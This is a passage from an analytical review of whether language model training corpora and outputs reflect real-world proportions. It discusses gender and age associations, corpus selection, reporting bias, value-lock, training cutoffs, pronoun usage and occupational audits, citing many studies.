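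However, the match was looser than the 0.90 suggests. Garg and colleagues report r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other explains. A correlation of 0.90 gives an r² of 0.81. They found an r² of 0.499 between recent news text and the 2015 workforce, and it was as low as 0.123 in at least one earlier decade. The match was weaker for ethnicity, with an r² of 0.279 for the associations between occupations and Hispanic surnames and only 0.065 for those with Asian surnames. The method couldn't cover Black Americans because they share too many surnames with white Americans.

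Comparisons between places also give mixed results. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019) used tweets from 51 US regions and 99 countries and found that some gender associations in the text correlate with real gaps between women and men. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) used Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75 to measure how strongly words for men are associated with careers, mathematics and science. The pattern in its title would be surprising if text simply recorded how unequal a country is, since rich countries don't generally have the widest gender gaps. But the text might still be accurate if women's and men's career choices differ more in rich countries.

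### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation means the text ranks occupations in roughly the right order, but the proportions can still all be wrong. Suppose that in every occupation, writers mention each man twice as often as each woman. The table shows the share of mentions that would go to women in three invented occupations.

| Real share of women | Share of women in the text |
|---|---|
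| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% |

Every figure in the text is between 9 and 17 points too low, yet the correlation with the real shares is 0.99.

Caliskan and colleagues' scores rank nurses above plumbers in association with women, but they don't give the percentage of nurses in the text who are women. Caliskan and colleagues also note that the embedding method "substantially" amplifies the signal in the raw counts of neighbouring words, so an association may be stronger in an embedding than in the corpus. Getting percentages requires counting gendered mentions directly, as *How far can bias go?* did for the Dolma corpus.

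The text shows signs of a uniform shift toward men, a kind of error that a correlation can't detect. In all nine decades that Garg and colleagues studied, even occupations with equal numbers of women and men lay closer to words for men than to words for women. In recent news text this gap nearly disappeared. But Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found that web text uses words for people in general more like words for men than words for women. Since about half of all people are women, this is a mismatch even without labour statistics for comparison.

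The text also matched stereotypes better than it matched the workforce. Bolukbasi and colleagues had asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how stereotypically male or female various occupations are. Garg and colleagues compared these ratings with the associations in recent news text and got an r² of 0.655, against 0.452 for the real shares of women and men in the same occupations. Where the text associated an occupation with women more strongly than the census figures would predict, the raters usually did too, and the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.811. In a preprint of the paper, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put the ratings and the real shares into one regression, where the ratings still predicted the associations in the text but the real shares no longer added anything detectable.

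The raters may not represent Americans in general, and the real shares and the ratings are so strongly correlated that a regression can't separate them cleanly. Still, the results suggest that news text reflects what people believe about occupations more closely than it reflects who works in them.

### Who writes the text and who selects it

Part of the mismatch could come from who writes the text. Bender and colleagues argue that every step from society to the finished web corpus leaves some people out.

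Some groups are underrepresented in online text even before anyone collects it to train a model. Young people and people in rich countries use the internet more, so they write more of it. Individual websites draw on even narrower groups. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. These figures are old, and both groups may have changed since. The Reddit figures also describe the people who linked to the pages, most of whom didn't write them.

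Some people come online and then leave. Bender and colleagues cite research documenting several cases on Twitter in which people who received death threats lost their accounts, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. The people who remain keep adding text, which makes the site even less welcoming to those who left.

Collectors then find some pages more easily than others because web crawlers, the programs that gather pages, follow links from one page to the next. Some older people in Britain and the United States write blogs about age discrimination, but few other sites link to these blogs, so a crawler is less likely to reach them.

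Finally, developers filter the pages that crawlers collect. For GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, OpenAI trained a program to select web pages similar to those in GPT-2's corpus. The choices of Reddit users thus influenced a second, much larger corpus. Bender and colleagues point out that nobody measured what else this filter removed. Only about 7% of GPT-3's training data was in languages other than English, so it could hardly be a fair sample of the world's writing.

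From this they conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than among the public. Their evidence gives good reasons to think that some groups are missing from the data, but it doesn't establish that conclusion, because it doesn't compare how often a view appears in the data with how many people hold it. They cite a count of 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data, but they give no matching figure for the population.

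We also can't tell which way a corpus is skewed just from knowing who is missing. Young adults often have less traditional views about gender than older people, so a corpus that over-represents the young could be less traditional about gender than the country is. The skew towards men might have the opposite effect. The filter that removes pages with "bad" words also removes some racist pages, because its list includes a few racial slurs. Selection makes a corpus unlikely to be a fair sample, but researchers have to measure the size and direction of the error separately for each topic.

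### Does size help?

An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper on choosing training data objected that modern training sets are too large to count as samples, and called them "the entire data universe".

Rogers replies that this would be true only if the data included everything that people say and write. The data don't, and she hopes they never will, because collecting all speech would raise ethical, legal and practical problems. Anything less is a sample, and a sample isn't representative just because it is large. People have unequal access to technology, and some are better able than others to keep their writing private or enforce their copyright. Platforms such as Facebook also keep huge amounts of conversation away from web crawlers. Rogers concludes that anyone who uses such a corpus should argue either that these biases are safe to ignore or that the benefits outweigh them.

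If 67% of a website's users are men, a random sample of 1,000 users will usually contain between 64% and 70% men, and a sample of a million will usually be within about 0.1 points of 67%. More data gives a more precise estimate of who uses the website, but it doesn't bring the estimate closer to the share of men in the whole population, which is about half.

### What people choose to write about

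A corpus could misrepresent society even if everyone wrote equally often and collectors kept every page, because people tend to leave out what is ordinary. This is called reporting bias.

The effect on proportions is easy to calculate. Let p be the real share of women in an occupation. Suppose writers mention a worker's sex at a rate f when the worker is a woman and at a rate m when the worker is a man. Then

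share of women in the text = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × m)

If writers are as likely to mention a person's sex for women as for men in an occupation, the text will have the right proportion of each. But suppose that 90% of nurses are women, and that writers mention a nurse's sex half the time for men but only 5% of the time for women. Women will then make up just 47% of the nurses whose sex is mentioned, and the occupation will look roughly evenly split.

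These rates are invented, and real text often shows the opposite pattern. If writers mainly commented on the unusual, female managers should have been over-represented in the news counts that Rudinger and colleagues examined, but they were heavily under-represented. This may be because many managers in the news run football or baseball teams, and almost all of those are men.

Outside the labour market, Bender and colleagues note that news organisations tend to ignore peaceful protests and report violent ones, so a model that learns from the news may link protest with violence more closely than it should. Movements that get little coverage hardly appear in the training text. Bender and colleagues also cite research showing that texts about mental illness overrepresent gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction.

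Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in the *New York Times* between 1988 and 2005. Words for Islam were closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the association grew after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001. Even if every article was accurate, the newspaper's archive is a poor source of information about Muslims in general, because newspapers have little reason to report on the many Muslims who had nothing to do with any attack.

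### The ages of women and men

Most of the evidence so far concerns occupations, where women and men really do differ and text can represent the difference accurately, exaggerate it or understate it. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) looks at age instead. Age gives an unusually firm baseline because a birth date and a dated photograph establish how old someone was, whereas people can argue about which workers count as managers. More importantly, the ages of women and men in the workforce have not clearly differed since 2009 in US labour statistics, so there is almost no real difference to exaggerate. Occupations with more women do not have younger workers either. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age was −0.021 in 2012 and −0.046 in 2023, both too small to distinguish from zero.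 If pictures and text consistently make women younger, they do not accurately describe the present workforce.

The study covered nearly 1.4 million images and videos. About 657,000 of the images came from Google searches for 3,495 kinds of people, such as doctors and neighbours. Three people judged the sex and age of each face, using seven age bands. Women were judged younger than men by 0.37 of a band in ordinary searches and by 0.29 when the search specified a sex, as in "female doctor". The gap was 0.71 in Wikipedia's pictures.

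To check whether the judges had simply thought women looked younger than they were, Guilbeault and colleagues used photographs of celebrities whose ages were on record. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film website IMDb, 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.35 years younger in Google Images. This rules out errors of perception, but film studios may prefer younger women, in which case these pictures accurately show who becomes famous.

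The comparison with the workforce avoids that problem but is coarse. Official figures on age by sex were available only for five broad industries, so the researchers averaged 867 occupations into those five groups. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every year of the official figures, but in Google's pictures men were older. In management, the age gap in Google's pictures was wider than the official gap in any year. The averages give rare occupations as much weight as common ones, unlike the workforce figures. This makes the exact sizes of the gaps uncertain, but it less easily explains the reversal in three of the five industries.

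The gap was slightly more common in pictures of well-paid and prestigious occupations, but these correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

Guilbeault and colleagues placed the same 3,495 kinds of people on two scales in GPT-2 Large, one from female to male and one from young to old. The correlation between the scales was 0.87, so kinds of people that were more male on the first scale tended to be older on the second. They found the same pattern in eight other models, including several word embeddings and GPT-4, with training data from 2013 to 2023. In real occupations, by contrast, the share of women is almost uncorrelated with the median age.

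The two aren't fully comparable. The list of roles includes "novice" and "chairman of the board", which differ in age almost by definition, and labour statistics don't cover all of these roles. The 0.87 correlation also can't be converted into years. Even so, the correlation is high, and the pictures show the same tendency.

### Beliefs about age, and ChatGPT's résumés

Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether such pictures affect people in an experiment with 459 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. A control group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same estimates.

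For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, those who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 1.75 years lower, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave one 0.64 years higher.

Much of this gap existed before anyone searched. Control participants gave age estimates 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought of as mostly female. Among people who had searched for occupations, the gap between the sexes was 0.84 years wider. That is probably the best estimate of what the pictures added, though an imperfect one. Participants were randomly assigned to search for occupations, but they picked their own pictures, and someone who already imagines dancers as young women may pick a young woman. Participants also gave their estimates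 right after searching, so the effect could have faded within the hour.

The control group preferred to hire younger people for occupations they saw as female and older people for those they saw as male, with a correlation of 0.58. They hadn't looked at any pictures of occupations, so they already had this preference before the experiment.

The last test used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Guilbeault and colleagues had it write résumés for 54 occupations, including 34,560 for applicants given one of 32 names. The women's and men's names were equally common and suggested similar ages and ethnic backgrounds. On average, ChatGPT made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, with degrees 1.3 years more recent and 0.92 years less experience. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's sex, the men were on average 1.3 years older than the women.

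It then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, which isn't wrong in itself, since older people usually have more experience. But each extra year of age raised men's scores about 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years the difference adds up to roughly one point, enough to matter only when applicants are nearly tied. Older men scored highest, while among young applicants women scored higher than men.

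Guilbeault and colleagues call this amplification. It is certainly a distortion, because the real gap is about zero. But we don't know how large the gap is, in years, in the training text, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT widened or narrowed it. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault says that the bias probably comes from human writing, but that its exact origin is very hard to find because companies keep their training methods secret.

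The paper suggests that too many of the people who write on Reddit and Wikipedia are men, and that a corpus with more equal numbers of female and male writers might help. (The surveys it cites for this are from 2011 and 2013.) The experiment gives some reason to doubt this would be enough. About half of its participants were women, and the control group still believed that people in mostly female occupations were younger. A corpus written by a perfect cross-section of the public would probably contain the same mistake.

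## Does training text carry outdated usage forward?

Even if a perfect cross-section of the public wrote the training text, it would come from many different years, because developers collect the pages that are online at the time and most of those were written earlier. If words and attitudes have changed since, a model learns the old ones along with the new and may keep reproducing them after most people have stopped using them. Such a model would fail even by the standard of the mirroring view.

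### Value-lock

Bender and colleagues named this danger value-lock. Social movements produce new words, norms and narratives, but software that relies on a language model may keep an older, less inclusive understanding in place because the model learned from text written before the change. Their example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about shootings of Black people, started articles sooner after each event, and created or updated articles about earlier shootings. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would not reflect these changes.

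They also explain why a model might not catch up later. New ways of describing an event can get lost in the volume of older text. Training a large model takes so much computing that, in their view, it "likely isn't feasible" even for large companies to retrain often enough. They allow that further training on a smaller set of texts might help, but somebody would have to choose those texts carefully and check that the training had worked.

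Later in 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues extended the idea in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They warn of "frozen moments", in which technology makes the norms of one community at one time permanent. People once called a doctor "he" by default and now say "he", "she" or "they". "Queer" was widely considered a slur until LGBT people reclaimed it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that if models keep the older habits, people may find it harder to establish the new ones, so value-lock could slow social change as well as lag behind it. They make an exception for a model meant to represent a particular community and time, which covers Goldberg's historian.

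Value-lock in this full sense happens only if the corpus lags behind present usage, the model's output lags too, and readers pick up its outdated usage. Researchers have tested the first two conditions more directly than the third, which concerns people's behaviour.

### A stock of old text

A corpus builds up over years, so whenever usage is changing, the average usage in it trails behind what people write now.

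Suppose a new term replaces an old one over 20 years. Writers choose the new term 5% of the time in the first year and 95% of the time in the twentieth, and the share rises by the same amount every year. Its share in the whole corpus is

corpus average = sum over all years of (text that year × share that year) / total text

If people produce the same amount of text each year, the new term accounts for 50% of uses in the corpus, although writers now choose it 95% of the time. If the amount of text grows by 20% a year, recent years carry more weight and the new term's share is about 74%. Because usage of the term rises in a straight line, its share in the corpus equals its actual usage at the average date of the text, which is nine and a half years ago in the first case and about four and a half years ago in the second.

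| Corpus | New term in the corpus | Matches usage of |
|---|---|---|
| Equal text every year | 50% | 9.5 years ago |
| Text grows 20% a year | 74% | 4.5 years ago |
| The same, with every page from the first ten years stored twice | 69% | 5.5 years ago |
| Text grows 20% a year, but the corpus ends two years early | 65% | 6.3 years ago |

The third row shows the effect of duplicates, and the last row shows the effect of a cutoff, the date after which a corpus contains no more text. People may also keep using a finished model for years, and the gap between its training text and current usage widens if usage is still changing. Digitised books add further delay because they may enter a corpus long after their authors wrote them.

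Text from before the change matters much less if the amount written each year has grown quickly. In this example, the new term's share was a constant 5% before it began to spread. If the same amount was written every year, adding the 20 years of text before the spread would lower the term's average share from 50% to 27.5%. If the amount grew by 20% a year, adding all earlier text would lower the average only from 74% to 72%.

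Real collections grow at very different rates. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, built one training set from news dating back to 1969. About 35% of its documents came from the last two years, 2018 and 2019, compared with 31% in the example with 20% growth. In another of their training sets, from news that began in 2007, the same two years supplied only 6%.

The way a system picks its words can exaggerate the lag. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers often make a model choose the most probable next word every time. In the example with growing text, most writers use the new term from the eleventh year on, but its share of the corpus passes 50% only in the fifteenth. A system that always chose the more common term would write only the old one for about four years after most people had switched. It would then write only the new one, even though some people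 still used the old one.

### Finding a model's date

Lazaridou and colleagues measured how quickly a model goes out of date after its training cutoff. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. A second model had the same design and amount of training text, but some of that text came from the test years. They compared the two by perplexity, a score that rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. The first model's perplexity was between 6% and 16% higher, depending on the collection of articles, and the gap grew as the test articles got newer. Larger models went out of date in the same way.

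The older model's predictions got worse faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. It did badly on the names of newly prominent politicians, and also on "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", the kind of vocabulary Bender and colleagues had in mind. But this experiment can't show whether a model favours the older part of its training text.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested this using monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, the paper identified the month whose versions the model predicted best and called it the model's effective cutoff. RedPajama, a model with public training data, had learned from a copy of Wikipedia made in March 2023, but its effective cutoff was mid-2019.

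This happened because more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where a file labelled 2023 can hold versions of articles from as early as 2016. Developers' filters for removing duplicates miss pages that differ by a small edit, and sometimes pages that differ only in spacing. Wikipedia's editors are therefore less likely to bring models up to date by revising old articles, because even if the revised version is in the corpus, so are many copies of the version it replaced.

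Duplicates can also make a model more current. The developers of the Pile, a widely used corpus, deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on the Pile matched March 2020 closely. After developers removed the extra copies, the best match moved to an earlier date. Cheng and colleagues also tested some of these older models on *New York Times* articles, each of which has one publication date, and found that the effective cutoff agreed with the stated one. The lag therefore seems to mainly affect text that exists in several versions.

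Models' answers to questions can also lag behind their training data. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) wrote 20,148 questions whose correct answers change over time, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct ones for 2019. ChatGPT, which had been through ordinary post-training, also did relatively better on earlier years.

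Zhao and colleagues then trained Llama 2 further on questions paired with their 2022 answers, without mentioning any date. When its answers to other questions were scored against those correct in 2022, its score rose by up to 62%. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model couldn't just repeat answers from this training. It had apparently learned many of the newer facts already but didn't give them by default. Training on answers from 2010 in the same way raised the score for 2010 to as much as 2.8 times its original level.

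A newer test, from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), uses verb tense and gives much more recent dates. The researchers gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there", and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past form such as "was" or a present or future form such as "is" or "will". The model's implied present is the first year for which the past forms are less likely. Across 13 base models, this was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training text, while Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia test was off by an average of 2.7 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text ended in December 2023, the verb test gave 2022 and the Wikipedia test gave May 2019.

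Van Adrichem and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one for working out when a model's training text ends. But the Wikipedia result may still be right, because Cheng and colleagues were looking for the version of a source that a model matches best, which can be years older than the last text it learned from. A model can use the past tense correctly for 2021 and still reproduce an encyclopedia's text from 2019. Neither test measures whether a model's words for people are up to date.

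### Why the output need not match the average

A model doesn't have to reproduce the corpus average given in the stock example, because it predicts each word from the words before it, and these often contain clues about the date and setting. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a model of a variety of language, defined by who produces the text, in what situation and in what period. A corpus that covers 20 years contains many varieties. A model could learn that "fireman" is common in old newspaper reports and "firefighter" in recent job advertisements, and use each word in the matching context.

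Van Adrichem and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 2, an open model whose training data they could count. The most frequent year in phrases such as "In 2008" was 2008 in the main training data and 2010 in the smaller, more carefully chosen set that the developers used last. But the model's choice of verb tense put the present in 2021 or 2022 after the first stage of training and in 2023 or 2024 after the second. People had written about 2008 very often but in the past tense, and the model learned which tense goes with which year.

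When the researchers asked directly for the current year, however, the base models gave inconsistent answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on model size and stage of training. After post-training, both sizes answered 2023 every time. A base model's grammar can therefore fit the date well even when the year it states is many years off.

Models also make mistakes about when facts were true. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models connect a fact with the period in which it was true, and reports that they do so unreliably and make errors no person would make. Many requests contain no clue about the date anyway. If someone asks for a short story about a fire, the model has little to draw on except what is common in stories about fires, including old ones.

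A model can produce the newer usage only if its training text contains it. The extreme case is a model trained only on old text, such as the embeddings that Garg and colleagues made from the books of a single decade. Someone using the 1950s embeddings in the 1990s would have missed women's later move into many occupations, and no information about the date could have corrected the omission.

A user can still supply some of what is missing. Lazaridou and colleagues looked at words that were new or had suddenly become common after their model's cutoff. The model's perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article but only 76 the second time, if the first was still within the text the model could use, because it could copy the word. This is useful, but copying "MeToo" from an earlier paragraph achieves much less than learning from the debate about it.

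### Which words are outdated?

Calling a usage outdated implies that people now write differently than they used to, so the evidence has to come with dates. Corpora sorted by year, successive editions of dictionaries and style guides, and surveys of speakers can provide this evidence, though they can disagree.

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that the Swedish gender-neutral pronoun "hen" was proposed in 1966, that some media outlets had banned it by 2012, and that the Swedish Academy's dictionary included it in 2014. A model that avoided "hen" in 2013 would have followed those outlets' rules but lagged behind the people who already used the word. In Spanish, the Royal Spanish Academy argued in 2020 that the masculine plural is acceptable for a mixed group and loses no information. A Spanish model that writes this way follows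 the Academy's position, and the usage that reformers object to is still current.

The English reforms that researchers test most often are at different stages of adoption. Neutral nouns such as "firefighter" go back to earlier feminist campaigns and are fairly well established. Singular "they" for a particular named person is newer and less widely accepted, although several style guides recommend it and Merriam-Webster made "they" its word of the year for 2019. Weidinger and colleagues write that such developments are widely regarded as a sign of social progress. That is a value judgment. To find out whether a model lags behind current usage, we need to know how many people have adopted the reforms.

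### Tests of word choice

Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson (2023), in *What social attitudes about gender does BERT encode?*, compared BERT, an early Google model, with 301 Americans from an earlier experiment. The participants had completed sentences such as "Sally is a ___ from Utah" with "firewoman", "fireman" or "firefighter", and had answered questions about the roles of women and men. The researchers divided them into progressive, moderate and conservative thirds, then calculated how well BERT predicted each group's choices.

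BERT fit the moderates best, with an average log-likelihood of −1.05 (closer to zero is better), followed by the conservatives at −1.08 and the progressives at −1.23. Guessing evenly among the three words would score about −1.10 if the logarithms are natural, so BERT wasn't a good model of any group. Its main fault was giving women the masculine form far more often than any group of people did. The masculine words were the most frequent in its training text, and a woman's name wasn't enough to outweigh that.

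This resembles what the stock example predicts, since the total count of a word overrode a clue in the sentence. But the count of "fireman" also depends on how many articles are about men who fight fires, so the error isn't necessarily due to old text. BERT's match with conservative respondents doesn't show a lag either, because they were surveyed at the same time as the progressives. BERT's choices were skewed towards some present-day speakers, and only a similar survey from an earlier decade could show whether those choices fitted past usage better.

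In a larger study, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, tested nine models from the GPT-3, Flan-T5 and Llama families. For each sentence they calculated

share of the neutral form = p(neutral) / (p(neutral) + p(feminine) + p(masculine))

where p is the probability that the model gives to a form such as "congressperson", "congresswoman" or "congressman". They asked for "correct" or "natural" language and compared the result with what the same model produced when the prompt asked it to sound conservative or progressive.

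For singular "they", the language that the models produced as correct or natural was closest to the language they produced as conservative. For nouns such as "congressperson", the results were mixed. When the prompts described attitudes, such as "traditional values" or a wish to be inclusive, nearly all the comparisons favoured the conservative language. The mixed results for nouns suggest that the models don't simply favour older language, since nouns would then show the same pattern as pronouns. Watson and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how far each reform has spread. If so, the models partly follow present usage.

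Their second experiment varied how much a prompt drew attention to word choice. The table gives the approximate percentages of singular "they" in sentences such as "Hayden left ___ computer on", calculated from their regression coefficients.

| What the prompt adds | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 5% |
| A reminder that there is a choice of pronoun | 8% | 32% |
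| A request for gender-inclusive language | 7% | 75% |
| A statement that the person uses "they" | 80% | 90% |

Half of the names in the test were typical of women or men, and most writers would use "she" or "he" for those, so the low figures in the first row don't show that the models were out of date. The other rows show that both models had learned the newer usage and would produce it when a prompt called for it. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, needed an explicit statement, whereas GPT-3.5, which had been post-trained, responded to a general request. Post-training may explain the difference, but GPT-3.5 may also have been much larger. All three Flan-T5 models had also been post-trained, yet a request for inclusive language had little effect on their answers.

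Models have become much better at using a person's stated pronouns. In an older benchmark, models read which pronouns a person uses and then filled a gap in a sentence about that person. When the pronoun was "they", the models were right 31% of the time. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, and GPT-4o scored 98.2% and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.1%. Both also scored above 90% on rare new pronouns such as "xe", compared with an average of 7.6% for the older models.

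DeepSeek-V3 scored only 24% on "they", but it also scored 21% on "he" and 16% on "she", which are long-established pronouns. Its score on "they" rose to 99.7% once the prompt included a few worked examples, so the original prompt probably hadn't made the task clear to the model. The test also gives the pronouns in advance, so it measures whether a model can use newer language on request, but not whether it does so without being asked.

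Default usage is easier to see in French, where writers often use masculine nouns for people in general. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) compared the answers of several models with two sets of answers written by people. The models' bias towards masculine forms fell between the levels in the two human sets, and Llama was fairer overall than the human writing. Both models and people rarely used explicitly inclusive forms, and more often used neutral wording such as "personne" ("person"). This suggests that the models roughly mirror current French writing, although two sets of answers are a small sample of it.

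### Discredited beliefs in medicine

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial models on false ideas about biological differences between races. They drew their questions from discussions among four physicians and from earlier research on medical trainees' misconceptions. They concluded that the models pass on race-based medicine.

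We can call this output a fault without settling a dispute over values, but it is less clear that outdated text caused it. If trainees still hold these misconceptions, a model could have learned them from recent text as easily as from old textbooks. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race in AI Models*, note that doctors still treat Black patients' pain less than white patients', probably in part because they underestimate it.

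Dated medical guidelines could help separate the two explanations. Suppose two false claims are equally common in today's writing, but guidelines dropped one of them 30 years ago and never contained the other. A model that learned mainly from outdated sources should repeat the first claim more often, while a model that reflected present misconceptions should repeat both about equally. The models that Omiye and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their results are better evidence that the problem can arise than of how common it is today.

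### Retraining, search and post-training

Developers now replace their models more often than Bender and colleagues expected in 2021. Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, Llama 3.1 of December 2023 and Llama 4 Maverick of August 2024, gaps of 15 and 8 months. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had cutoffs nine months apart, in October 2023 and July 2024. Developers can also sometimes make a model more current without starting again. OLMo 2's implied present moved forward by about two years during its short second stage of training.

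The prediction that frequent retraining wouldn't be feasible has therefore not held up, but a recent cutoff solves only part of the problem. RedPajama's training data included a current copy of Wikipedia, but older copies outnumbered it. Training data may also contain little about the last months before a cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years afterwards. *TiEBe* (2025), a set of questions about notable events around the world, found a clear drop in accuracy for events from 2023 to 2025, partly because some of them happened after the models' cutoffs. Zhao and colleagues suspect that sparse coverage of recent events also explains why Llama 2 did better on answers from 2021 than on those from 2022, even after the extra training.

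Many chatbots can now search the web, which gives them current text as they write. The results on new words suggest that this should help with names, facts and vocabulary, but it may do less for habits of writing. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year, the models stated that year in 94.6% of cases but changed their verb tenses to match in only 1.7%. Pronouns seem more flexible than tenses, since one sentence in the prompt raised Llama's use of "they" from about 4% to 80%. But someone has to add that sentence, and the pages a search finds may themselves be old.

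Post-training can change a model's default for everyone, and it can bring the model up to date with common usage or push it ahead. Gadhia and colleagues found that each stage of training after the first made one model more likely to write about women. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) similarly aims to use post-training to make models write inclusively throughout in Polish, where masculine forms dominate. It warns that models centred on masculine forms could slow or even stop the move towards inclusive language. That is a prediction about Polish speakers, who may not copy what they read. If most of them still write in the older way, the retrained model will be ahead of them, and anyone who wants models to mirror current usage should count that as the same kind of error as being behind.

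## Do models' outputs match real-world proportions?

Occupations allow a more direct test than pronouns do. A researcher can have a model invent a thousand engineers, count the women and compare the result with official figures. These audits seem to contradict each other. Some find too few women in male-dominated jobs, while others find too many women in almost every job. However, the audits used different models, tasks and baselines.

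### Early audits

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues collected 396,000 completions from the smallest version of GPT-2. They gave the model openings such as "The woman works as a", sometimes adding an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political view, and recorded the job that came next. For 44 common jobs, they compared the share of women in the completions with US figures for 2019.

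Most of the shares GPT-2 produced were close to the official figures. Where they differed, GPT-2 usually made jobs look less segregated than they are. In jobs with less than 25% women, its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high, and in jobs with more than 75% women it was 6.5 points too low.

The same completions look more stereotyped if we ask which jobs women got. Half of the women had one of just 8 jobs, while half of the men had one of 16. The five most common jobs accounted for 41% of GPT-2's women but only 17% of working women in the United States. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. GPT-2 made 11% of women nurses, when the real figure is about 4%. A model can therefore get the share of women among nurses about right and still make far too many women nurses. (It also made 4% of Buddhist men monks. By Kirk and colleagues' estimate, every Buddhist centre in the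 country would need more than 70 monks for that to be true.)

Their method can't detect one kind of error. They gave GPT-2 equal numbers of openings about women and men, then weighted the answers to match the real workforce. In simplified form,

share of women in a job = w × p(job | woman) / (w × p(job | woman) + (1 − w) × p(job | man))

where w is the share of women in the workforce and p(job | woman) is how often GPT-2 gives that job to a woman. Since w comes from official figures, the result would be the same even if GPT-2, left to choose, wrote about men nine times out of ten.

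Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, extended their Norwegian work to ten models and to official figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used the same hidden-word test, now with 28 words such as "she" and "the uncle", and used each model's probabilities to class occupations as mostly female, mostly male or balanced (at least 45% of each sex). A model's descriptive score is the percentage of occupations whose category matches the official figures. Its normative score is the percentage classed as balanced, whatever the official figures are.

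Every model scored higher on the descriptive measure (34% to 49%) than on the normative one (19% at best). But even the descriptive scores are poor, given that there are only three categories. RoBERTa Large, an English model, scored 34.6% on the British data without getting a single male-dominated or balanced occupation right. It classed no occupation as balanced, so it must have classed every male-dominated one as female-dominated. The two French models erred in the opposite direction and got only male-dominated occupations right. A model can therefore score 35% by giving nearly the same answer for every occupation, and a score reached that way is weak evidence that the model reflects society.

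### Choosing between a doctor and a nurse

In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models released that year sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. The sentences were ambiguous, but the models pointed this out only 5% of the time. The researchers also swapped the two jobs and the two pronouns, so that grammar or the situation alone couldn't produce a gendered pattern.

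On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They didn't rely on stereotypes when names indicated each person's gender. In sentences such as "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", they chose the person whose name matched the pronoun at least 97% of the time.

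Kotek and colleagues then compared the choices with US labour statistics and with an earlier study's ratings of how strongly people associate each job with men or women. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For "he", tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the two values were nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.46.

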